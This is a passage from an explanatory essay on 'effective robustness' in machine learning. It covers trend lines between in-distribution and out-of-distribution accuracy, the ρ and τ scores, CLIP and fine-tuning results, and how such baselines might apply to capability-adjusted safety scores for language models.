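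Teney and colleagues applied standard training methods to five other datasets and found some inverse pattern in four. The pattern was clear for abstracts of scientific papers from different periods and for pictures of birds whose backgrounds are reversed in the test set, though the design of the bird dataset practically guarantees it. It was slight for yearbook portraits, appearing only among the most accurate models. As Teney and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't establish how common inverse trends are. The results do qualify the earlier finding that longer training moved the CIFAR-10 and satellite models along the line. On Camelyon17, longer training can lower OOD accuracy while raising ID accuracy, so training time can change the residual.

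Wrong labels can also reverse a trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images from the same source as those on which Miller and colleagues found a tight line, but arranged the training set so that an image's region of the world partly predicted its label. They then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 models with various designs and settings. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The trend was positive for models trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for models that were trained on the corrupted labels but didn't memorise them all.

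Coloured handwritten digits gave a similar result. The task is to say whether a digit is below five, and the colour gives a hint that can mislead. The trend was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. Sanyal and colleagues present evidence that wrong labels alone, without the misleading hint, do not reverse the trend in these datasets.

Their explanation is that no genuine feature of a picture predicts a wrong label, so a model can only memorise it by using irrelevant details. These do little harm on ID pictures but become a liability when the shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses *n* irrelevant features with weights between τ and *M*. The shift pushes against these weights by γ on average, with random spread σ, and *C* is the largest margin by which the classifier gets any unshifted example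 in the positive class right. If *C* is no more than τγ*n*, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = *n*(τγ − *C*/*n*)²/(2σ²*M*²).

Suppose, for illustration, that all the weights are 1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *C* = 5. The probability of an error is then at least 46% with 20 irrelevant features, and an error is practically certain with 100. More data may not help, because if the share of wrong labels stays constant, a larger training set contains more of them, and the classifier needs more irrelevant features to memorise them. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

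A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the satellite experiment also adds an artificial regional hint, so these results don't show that ordinary labelling errors reverse most trends. Still, the experiment reversed the trend by changing the training data while keeping the same subject matter and OOD test set. A tight line for one set of satellite models is therefore weak evidence about another set trained differently.

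### When the line bends

Two scores can also be closely related without following a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied shifts that change only the proportions of two groups. In one of their six datasets, most cats in the training pictures are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so the minority group is outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The majority group makes up 90% of the training and ID test data but half of the OOD test data. The team trained 500 models on each dataset, varying the network design, training time and other settings.

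Liang and colleagues find that accuracy on the minority follows a curve, which they call a "moon shape", when plotted against accuracy on the majority. The curve bends most in the three datasets with misleading associations, such as the one between cats and indoor scenes, and less in the three where the minority is merely rare. Along some parts of the curve, models that do better on the majority consistently do worse on the minority.

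Poor accuracy on the minority group has little effect on ID accuracy because that group makes up little of the ID test set. In an invented example, the minority is 10% of the ID test set and 50% of the OOD test set. A model with 90% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority has an ID accuracy of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87% and an OOD accuracy of 75%. A second model with 95% and 50% has higher ID accuracy (90.5%) but lower OOD accuracy (72.5%). The same arithmetic applies to an early explanation of the line in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, which treats both test sets as mixtures of easy and hard images in different proportions. The trend is straight if accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones, and curved if that relation is curved.

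Liang and colleagues regard their result as an extension of the earlier work, since OOD accuracy remains predictable. But the shape of the relationship matters for effective robustness. A straight line fitted to an upward-bending curve passes below the points at both ends and above those in the middle. The best models then get positive residuals and average ones negative, even if every model lies exactly on the curve. A high *R²* doesn't rule this out, so one also has to check whether the residuals form a pattern.

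### What a rising line can hide

Relying on a spurious feature can produce a downward trend, but a tight upward trend does not rule out such reliance. The same shortcut may raise accuracy on both the ID and OOD test sets.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), for example, discusses a standard version of the coloured digits with three sources, labelled +90%, +80% and −90% after the relation between colour and label. A classifier that looks only at colour would score about 90% on the first, 80% on the second and 10% on the third. Suppose another classifier looks only at shape and scores 75% on all three. If the first source is the ID data and the second is the OOD data, the colour classifier scores higher on both, and the accuracies of classifiers that rely on colour to different degrees will tend to form a rising line. If the third source is the OOD data instead,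 the trend is downward. The +80% source is also a distribution shift, but it can't reveal reliance on colour because colour still helps there.

The choice of training sources has a similar effect. In *TCRI*'s experiments, standard methods did badly on the −90% source and well on the other two. Adding a +70% source left a wide gap between the worst source and the typical one. Adding a −80% source, where the correlation between colour and label is also reversed, narrowed the gap considerably.

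A benchmark meant to detect shortcuts is therefore suspect if accuracy on it rises steadily with ID accuracy. It may still be valid, because this pattern can also appear when all the tested models rely on the shortcut equally and differ only in how well they use other features. Telling these cases apart requires models known to avoid the shortcut. If they score no better than the line predicts, the benchmark probably doesn't measure what its makers intended.

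Miller and colleagues say that two data sources have the *correlation property* for a family of models if some fixed increasing function of ID accuracy predicts the OOD accuracy of every model in the family to within a margin α. The property is defined for a particular pair of sources, family of models and margin, so a line found for one combination is no evidence that the property holds for another.

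Neither explanation of the line gives much reason to expect one between language models' capability and safety scores. Capability tests and safety tests use different tasks, and developers train models specifically to refuse, which resembles the case where the classifier's weights depend on the direction of the shift. Safety scores may still rise with capability, but researchers have to establish this separately for each safety test, using weak as well as strong models and looking within model families as well as across them.

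## How effective robustness is calculated and what it found

Where ordinary models do fall near a rising line, Taori and colleagues turn the line into a score in four steps:

1. Choose the reference models. They use *standard models*, classifiers that nobody designed for robustness and that learned only from ImageNet's usual training set of a thousand classes.
2. Convert each standard model's ID and OOD accuracy to the logit scale and fit a straight line.
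3. Look up the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for the model under study, given its ID accuracy, and convert it back to a percentage.
4. Subtract that prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

In symbols, acc₁(f) is the ID accuracy of model f, acc₂(f) is its OOD accuracy, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

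Deciding which models count as standard takes some judgement. Taori and colleagues include networks trained with AutoAugment, which alters the training pictures in automatically chosen ways, but they class CutMix and mixup, which combine training pictures, as robustness interventions. Other choices are defensible and would move the line a little. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix lies 1.1 points below the line on ImageNet-V2, so counting it as standard would slightly lower the line and raise most other models' residuals.

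The earlier pair of hypothetical classifiers had 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, and 90% and 76%, respectively. Suppose the line is probit(y) = 0.9 · probit(x) − 0.3, an invented example that uses the probit scale instead of the logit scale. An ID accuracy of 80% is 0.84 on the probit scale, so the line gives 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.3 = 0.46, or an OOD accuracy of 67.6%. For an ID accuracy of 90%, it gives 0.85, or 80.3%. The first classifier has ρ = 75 − 67.6 = +7.4 points, and the second has ρ = 76 − 80.3 = −4.3 points.

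### Why an intervention needs a second score

A method can raise ρ by making a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute *relative robustness*, which compares the altered model f′ with the model f from which it was made:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Suppose f lies exactly on the invented line, with 90% ID and 80.3% OOD accuracy, and a robustness method turns it into a classifier with 80% and 75%. The new classifier has ρ = +7.4 because it loses less under the shift than its ID accuracy would suggest, but τ = −5.3 because it labels shifted pictures less accurately than the original. If f instead starts with 80% and 67.6%, and a method brings it to 90% and 76%, then τ = +8.4 and ρ = −4.3. The method has improved OOD accuracy, but any ordinary way of reaching 90% ID accuracy would have improved it more, so calling it a robustness method would be misleading. A useful intervention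 needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

The two scores are connected by a simple identity:

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))].

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness, and the second is the change in OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the change in ID accuracy. In the first example, they are +7.4 and −12.7, which add up to −5.3. The earlier classifier that guesses on half its CIFAR-10 pictures is an extreme case, with ρ of almost +16 and τ of about −43.

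### What 204 classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They used 78 standard models as the baseline and compared them with 86 models that had some robustness intervention and 30 that had learned from much more data. (These numbers add up to 194, and they don't explain the difference.)

Many of the conditions are *synthetic shifts*, in which a program alters existing pictures, such as by adding blur, noise or artificial snow. Seven are *natural shifts*, which use unmodified pictures from another source. These include ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. When a shifted test set covers only some of the classes, Taori and colleagues also compute ID accuracy on those classes alone, so that both axes measure the same task. People had checked the labels of the natural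 test sets, and an experiment with human labellers found similar accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. A perfect classifier should therefore lose almost no accuracy on the natural shifts.

The line fits well on three of the four shifts between image datasets. *R²* is 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.95 for single frames from a video dataset. It is only 0.83 for frames from a YouTube video dataset, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

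On these shifts, most robustness methods gave no consistent gain over the line. The models with the clearest gains were trained on more data, and even these gains were small. The following models from the appendix illustrate the range on ImageNet-V2.

| Model | Training | ID accuracy | ρ in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million extra pictures | 88.3% | +1.11 |
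| ResNet-101 | 300 million extra pictures | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | Full ImageNet, about 21,800 classes | 84.8% | −1.35 |
| ResNet-50 | Pictures with motion blur | 67.5% | +1.49 |
| ResNet-50 | Pictures with defocus blur | 31.9% | +1.30 |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 69.8% | +1.01 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | −0.77 |

For NoisyStudent, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and the actual drop is 7.5 points. Its positive residual therefore closes only about an eighth of the gap. The two models trained on 300 million extra pictures differ in the sign of their residual, so the number of pictures can't be the whole explanation. (What the extra data contain probably matters too.)

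The blur models show why τ is necessary. The model trained on defocus blur has a larger ρ than NoisyStudent, even though its ImageNet accuracy is only 31.9%, less than half that of a standard ResNet-50. Sorting the table by ρ alone would rank it above NoisyStudent, which has an accuracy of 88.3%.

Residuals of one or two points are also close to the ordinary scatter. The standard models tested by Taori and colleagues have ρ values from about −0.9 to +1.0 on ImageNet-V2, although the paper says that a model without special robustness properties has ρ = 0. Even four ResNet-50s with standard training and nearly identical ID accuracy have residuals of −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. A new method's half-point gain could therefore easily come from a minor detail of training. NoisyStudent's +1.11 is somewhat more impressive than GoogLeNet's +1.01, because a point is harder to gain at around 80% accuracy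 than at around 58%, but it is not a large effect.

Some residuals are larger on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The best models trained on extra data reach ρ = +29.1. Some of them were trained on a billion Instagram pictures, which may well include paintings and drawings, so it's unclear how much of the shift was new to them. One model trained only on ImageNet, with a method meant to resist deliberately misleading changes, has ρ = +22.7 and τ = +5.7. So the finding that robustness methods rarely help holds for the study's main natural shifts, but not for every natural shift.

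### Robustness to one shift and robustness to another

A model that does better than expected on artificially corrupted images doesn't necessarily do so on natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a classifier, had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Effective robustness to corruptions was more strongly correlated with effective robustness on single video frames, at 0.61 for one video set and 0.52 for the other.

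A value of ρ applies only to the pair of test sets used to calculate it, so calling a model "robust" means little without naming the shift. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting training pictures, has a ρ of +14.2 on artificial corruptions and +10.2 on ImageNet-R, but −0.08 on ImageNet-V2. Depending on the test set, one could call it one of the most robust models in the collection or an ordinary one.

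Raw scores can make different kinds of robustness seem more closely related than they are. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between classifiers' robustness on video and their accuracy on pictures with altered colours. Taori and colleagues later found much weaker correlations, between 0.1 and 0.5. They suspect that ordinary accuracy inflated the earlier correlations, since more accurate models do better on both tests. The two studies also prepared their videos differently, so this may not be the only reason. Taori and colleagues also checked the link directly, using a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. When saturation is altered, this model loses 1% of accuracy, compared with 12% for a baseline model. If resistance to colour changes made models robust on video, this model should also lose far less accuracy than the baseline on video, but it loses 18%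 and the baseline loses 19%.

### Adversarial training on video

ρ and τ conflict most clearly on a video test, where a classifier labels one frame and up to 20 similar frames around it. ID accuracy counts only the central frame. OOD accuracy counts a clip as correct only if the classifier gets every frame right, so a label that changes between frames makes the whole clip an error.

*Adversarial training*, which trains a classifier on pictures with tiny changes computed to mislead it, ought to help here because neighbouring frames also differ by small changes. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust clips, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, far more than any method achieved on ImageNet-V2. But Taori and colleagues give an average τ of −8.5 for the ResNet-50 models. For the YouTube clips, the average ρ was +4.9 and the average τ was −0.7.

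The +6.7 and the −8.5 describe different groups of models. Among ResNet-50 variants alone, the average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was +4.3. If the original ResNet-50 lies near the line, the identity above implies that the fall in ID accuracy alone should have lowered these models' OOD accuracy by about 13 points, and they recovered a little over four of those points. Adversarial training does greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the appendix score between 48% and 62% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the standard one.

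I would not call these models failures, because their labels are unusually steady for models of their accuracy. This is a real property that shows up in ρ but not in raw OOD accuracy.

They may offer ideas to combine with a more accurate model, but the standard ResNet-50 is the better choice for classifying video. High accuracy and effective robustness are compatible, since NoisyStudent has high accuracy and ρ = +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on the YouTube clips.

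A few simpler methods had positive scores on both measures for single YouTube frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures gave ρ = +5.4 and τ = +6.3, and training on pictures with Gaussian noise gave +3.6 and +4.0. These gains did not carry over to the other natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the JPEG model had ρ = −0.21. The linear fit is also loosest for the YouTube frames, so the gains are weak evidence of general robustness.

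### The bend in ImageNet-A

A single straight line doesn't fit one of the seven natural shifts, ImageNet-A. This dataset contains only pictures from Flickr and other sites that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on them, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above that accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so the plot has a sharp bend, or "knee", at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

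The selection alone can produce such a bend. Mania and Sra observed that a better classifier rarely fails on a picture that a worse one gets right. If this never happened and the ResNet-50 got 90% of a pool of pictures right, the filtered test set would be the other 10%, and every weaker model would fail on all of it. A model with 91% accuracy on the pool would get a tenth of the filtered pictures right, and one with 95% would get half of them right. Accuracy on the filtered set would therefore stay at zero up to 90% accuracy on the pool and then rise by ten points for each additional point, even though no model in the example has any special robustness.

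As with the moon-shaped curves, a single line through these points would give the best models positive residuals merely because the trend bends. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines, one on each side of the ResNet-50's accuracy. They split the data there because ImageNet-A's makers used that model as a filter, which is easier to justify than choosing a split afterwards to suit the points. With the split baseline, robustness interventions make little difference on ImageNet-A.

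A rank correlation can't detect a bend in the trend. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 97.9% between ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet accuracy even though the trend bends, because models rank in nearly the same order on both. A high capabilities correlation is therefore no reason to assume that the relationship is linear.

Filtering also makes a test look harder than it will be for later models. Taori and colleagues mention SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning about text whose makers filtered the questions in a similar way. When SWAG was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT reached 86%. The same concern applies to any safety test, such as TruthfulQA, whose makers chose questions that a particular model failed.

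### An earlier correction for accuracy

Researchers had tried to separate robustness from accuracy before anyone fitted such a baseline. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, so that hard corruptions wouldn't dominate the result. The average over the 15 kinds is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

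This score improves whenever a classifier becomes more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a *relative* corruption error, which first subtracts the error rate on clean pictures. For corruption c at severity s, it is

Relative CE = Σₛ(Eₛ,c − E_clean) / Σₛ(Eₛ,c^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet),

where E is an error rate. The average over the corruptions is the relative mCE. It measures how much accuracy a classifier loses to corruption, as a percentage of what AlexNet loses.

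| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The ResNet-50 is much more robust than AlexNet by mCE but slightly less robust by relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that accuracy explains most of the apparent progress between the two. Some improvements remain under relative mCE, however. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than the ResNet-50 on clean pictures, but corruption adds fewer errors to its total, so it does better on both corruption scores.

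Data from Taori and colleagues, covering 38 kinds of corruption, support the same comparison with AlexNet. On average, corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 21.6% and the ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 41.6%, a drop of about 35 points for each.

Relative corruption error is a cruder adjustment than ρ. It effectively draws a baseline through a single reference model, AlexNet, and assumes that equally robust classifiers all lose the same number of percentage points. Suppose a corruption lowers every classifier's accuracy by 0.95 probit units. A classifier with 68% clean accuracy then loses about 37 points, one with 90% loses 27 and one with 98% loses 11. Relative corruption error would make the 98% classifier look more than three times as robust as the 68% one, while a line fitted on the probit scale would give all three a residual of zero. A classifier that guesses at random also scores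 well on relative corruption error, as it does on the plain drop in accuracy.

Despite these flaws, continued use of the relative score would have discouraged people from presenting accuracy gains as robustness gains. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, write that later work on corruption moved from measures that control for capability to ones that correlate with it more strongly. Two papers from 2020 show that both kinds of measure were in use that year, though they are too few to establish a trend. *Graphs for deep learning representations* uses relative mCE so that better accuracy on clean images isn't mistaken for robustness. *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, which tests a new training method, summarises its ImageNet-C results with average corruption error and mCE, both of which improve with general accuracy.

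Because of this history, Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design to adjustments that researchers can leave out. If a raw safety score rises with capability and becomes popular, they argue, developers will be under pressure to raise it by building more capable models, whatever its inventors recommended. A residual such as ρ is easier to ignore, because anyone can still use the raw score from which it is computed.

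## How training data and the choice of reference models change the residual

The standard models behind Taori and colleagues' trend line were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Many later classifiers are first trained on another, usually larger dataset (*pretraining*) and then on images for the task at hand (*fine-tuning*). It isn't obvious that these models should share a baseline with classifiers that weren't pretrained.

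Miller and colleagues studied this with networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy, and the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as the models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the fine-tuned networks formed a separate line, which also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small.

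Miller and colleagues conjecture that the difference has to do with viewpoint. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help a network classify images from a wildlife camera at a new site. Satellite images are always taken from directly above, so training on varied angles would help less. They didn't test this, and their results can't be used to predict whether pretraining creates a separate line for a new dataset.

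They also ran ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures *zero-shot*, meaning without any fine-tuning. This is possible because ImageNet's classes cover CIFAR-10's ten. The networks did not fall on the usual line. Their accuracy on the old and rebuilt test sets was closer to equal, though still lower on the rebuilt one. So part of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, and part from harder pictures.

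### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The best-known model off the line is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which rewards the networks for giving similar lists to a picture and its own caption and dissimilar lists to mismatched pairs. To classify a picture zero-shot, CLIP compares it with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest match.

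On the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues used, every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the ImageNet line. CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. A small part of this advantage came from writing class names to suit each test set, which added five points to CLIP's average effective robustness, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. For example, the YouTube frames have a class "person". An ImageNet classifier has to pool its classes for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver to predict it, while CLIP can use the word "person".

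CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the cause of its residual was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the test-time prompts and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset of the same dataset moves a model along the line.

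One test of whether captions explain CLIP's effective robustness used 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. A CLIP model trained on the photographs with this text and an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the new CLIP model from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

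Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping CLIP-like pictures but removing nearly all the language. They took a network trained on the pictures in YFCC, a Flickr collection, without the captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of those pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pictures and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

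The remaining candidates did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different test sentences, some sentences raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses also did. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training pictures accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help only by making it easy to collect varied pictures.

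The experiment with identical photographs is strong evidence about captions, but its models reached only about 30% to 50% accuracy on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP reaches 76%. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments covered low accuracies, and still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

### What fine-tuning takes away

CLIP's advantage also shrinks when it is fitted to ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer on ImageNet's training photographs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. A new layer trained on only 16 labelled photographs per class matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is less robust.

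In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen and colleagues tracked the decline in effective robustness during training. They took networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 rose and then vanished, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Some effective robustness remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had almost none at any point in training.

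At its peak, the most accurate of these networks correctly classified 10% of the pictures that every reference model got wrong. This fits Mania and Sra's argument, which depends on models sharing their mistakes. But CLIP with a newly fitted final layer still made unusual mistakes and was practically on the line, so such mistakes aren't enough for a positive residual.

Andreassen and colleagues suspected that networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget their pretraining. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved none of the effective robustness.

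A simpler trick worked better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ that of the fine-tuned one, the new model uses

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

with α between 0 and 1. They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces something no better than an untrained one. Here the networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all the way between them.

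The accuracies below come from Wortsman and colleagues. The predictions come from the line Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2: logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Line predicts | ρ in points | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| New final layer | 85.2% | 75.8% | 75.5% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
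| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| Weights averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 77.7% | +1.8 | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning removes the whole residual on ImageNet-V2 even though it raises accuracy there by 6.3 points. Averaging the weights restores less than a third of the residual but gives the highest accuracy in every column.

The fine-tuned model's residual is also sensitive to hyperparameters. For a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, while accuracy under shift differed by up to 8. Changing such settings had moved models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 along the line. With a pretrained model, however, a change that barely affects ID accuracy can shift the residual by more than CLIP's entire lead on ImageNet-V2.

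No one kind of fine-tuning seems to preserve accuracy under shift best in every case. In the table, training only the final layer preserves more of it than training the whole network. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compares seven methods on different images, finds the opposite, with 61% for the final layer alone and 73% for the whole network. Both figures are raw OOD accuracies, so they don't show which method leaves the larger residual.

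### A baseline with two ID test sets

All these values of ρ treat ImageNet accuracy as ID accuracy, including for models that never trained on ImageNet. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues show why this is a problem in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line. When they used accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

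A model does relatively badly on test pictures that differ from its training pictures, so a line that uses accuracy on those pictures to predict OOD accuracy gives a low prediction for it. Its actual OOD accuracy is higher than that, so the model looks robust even though neither the model nor its OOD accuracy has changed.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies at once, one for each source of training data. If x is a model's accuracy on the ImageNet test set and y its accuracy on the YFCC test set, the baseline is

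β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and least squares on the logit scale supplies w₁, w₂ and b. With two predictors, the trend line becomes a plane.

In an invented example with w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.42, one model has 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, a second has 50% and 70%, and both have 50% OOD accuracy. The second model looks more robust if only ImageNet accuracy is used to predict OOD accuracy, and the first looks more robust if only YFCC accuracy is used. The plane uses both and predicts 50% for each model, so neither has a residual.

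Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of the two ID accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained such models on parts of each collection and on mixtures of the two. They did the same with LAION, another collection of captioned images. The table gives residuals, in points, averaged over four shifts: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) and ObjectNet.

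| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models shrinks from 11 points to almost nothing. The third column also shows how much the choice of reference models matters. If the baseline were fitted to ImageNet models alone, the average ImageNet model would have a residual of about zero. Shi and colleagues fitted their single-test baseline to all the models together, and the LAION models raised it enough to leave ordinary ImageNet models five points below it.

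Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit to the models used for fitting, so models left out of the fitting are a better test. With the second predictor, the average residual for downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION fell from +22.6 to +1.3, though it was still +7.5 on ImageNet-R. The residual went from +5.4 to −1.3 for one group of downloaded YFCC models, and from −1.3 to +2.0 for LAION models with ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. For WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning, it fell from +8.3 to +4.7, so some of the method's benefit may be real.

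Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers, while Fang and colleagues call them robust because of their data. Their measurements are compatible. Broad training data make a model better at recognising sketches than its ImageNet accuracy suggests, and also better on its own ID test set. Whether to control for accuracy on that test set as well as on ImageNet depends on what the residual is for. Controlling for both makes sense when testing whether a training method gets more out of its data, but someone who needs a program that recognises sketches has no reason to discount what CLIP learned from the web.

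The correction could also remove too much. LAION may well contain drawings. If it does, accuracy on LAION images partly measures accuracy on drawings, and controlling for it removes some of what ImageNet-Sketch is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their OOD test sets may not be fully OOD for models trained on web data.

### Base, chat and reasoning models

The two-test baseline requires knowing what each model was trained on, and Shi and colleagues say that it doesn't directly apply to models with private training data. This excludes most leading language models. They are also unsure what counts as the training data of a model with averaged weights, and some language models are made this way. For example, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages weights to combine the varied answers of an early stage of fine-tuning with the accuracy of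 a later one.

Language models also differ in the training that follows pretraining. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. A *chat model* has also been trained to follow instructions and usually to refuse some requests. A *reasoning model* has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. An invented example shows what can happen when we fit one line to a mix of these types. The model under study is a chat model with a capability score of 70 and a refusal score of 52.

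| Reference models | Trend line | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.1 × capability + 10 | 17 | +35 |
| Chat models | 0.5 × capability + 20 | 55 | −3 |
| Both, in equal numbers and with the same capability scores | 0.3 × capability + 15 | 36 | +16 |

The model refuses slightly less than a fit to chat models alone predicts from its capability, but adding base models to the fit gives it a large positive residual of +16. A developer could report that residual with every score accurate.

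If chat models are compared only with other chat models, the fitted line already includes the usual effect of safety training, because chat models have generally had some. The standard image models, in contrast, had no robustness training. A developer whose safety training works as well as everyone else's therefore gets a residual of zero, even if that training prevents a great deal of harm. Fitting the line to base models avoids this problem, but a chat model's residual then includes the effects of everything that changed after pretraining, even learning to answer in the expected format.

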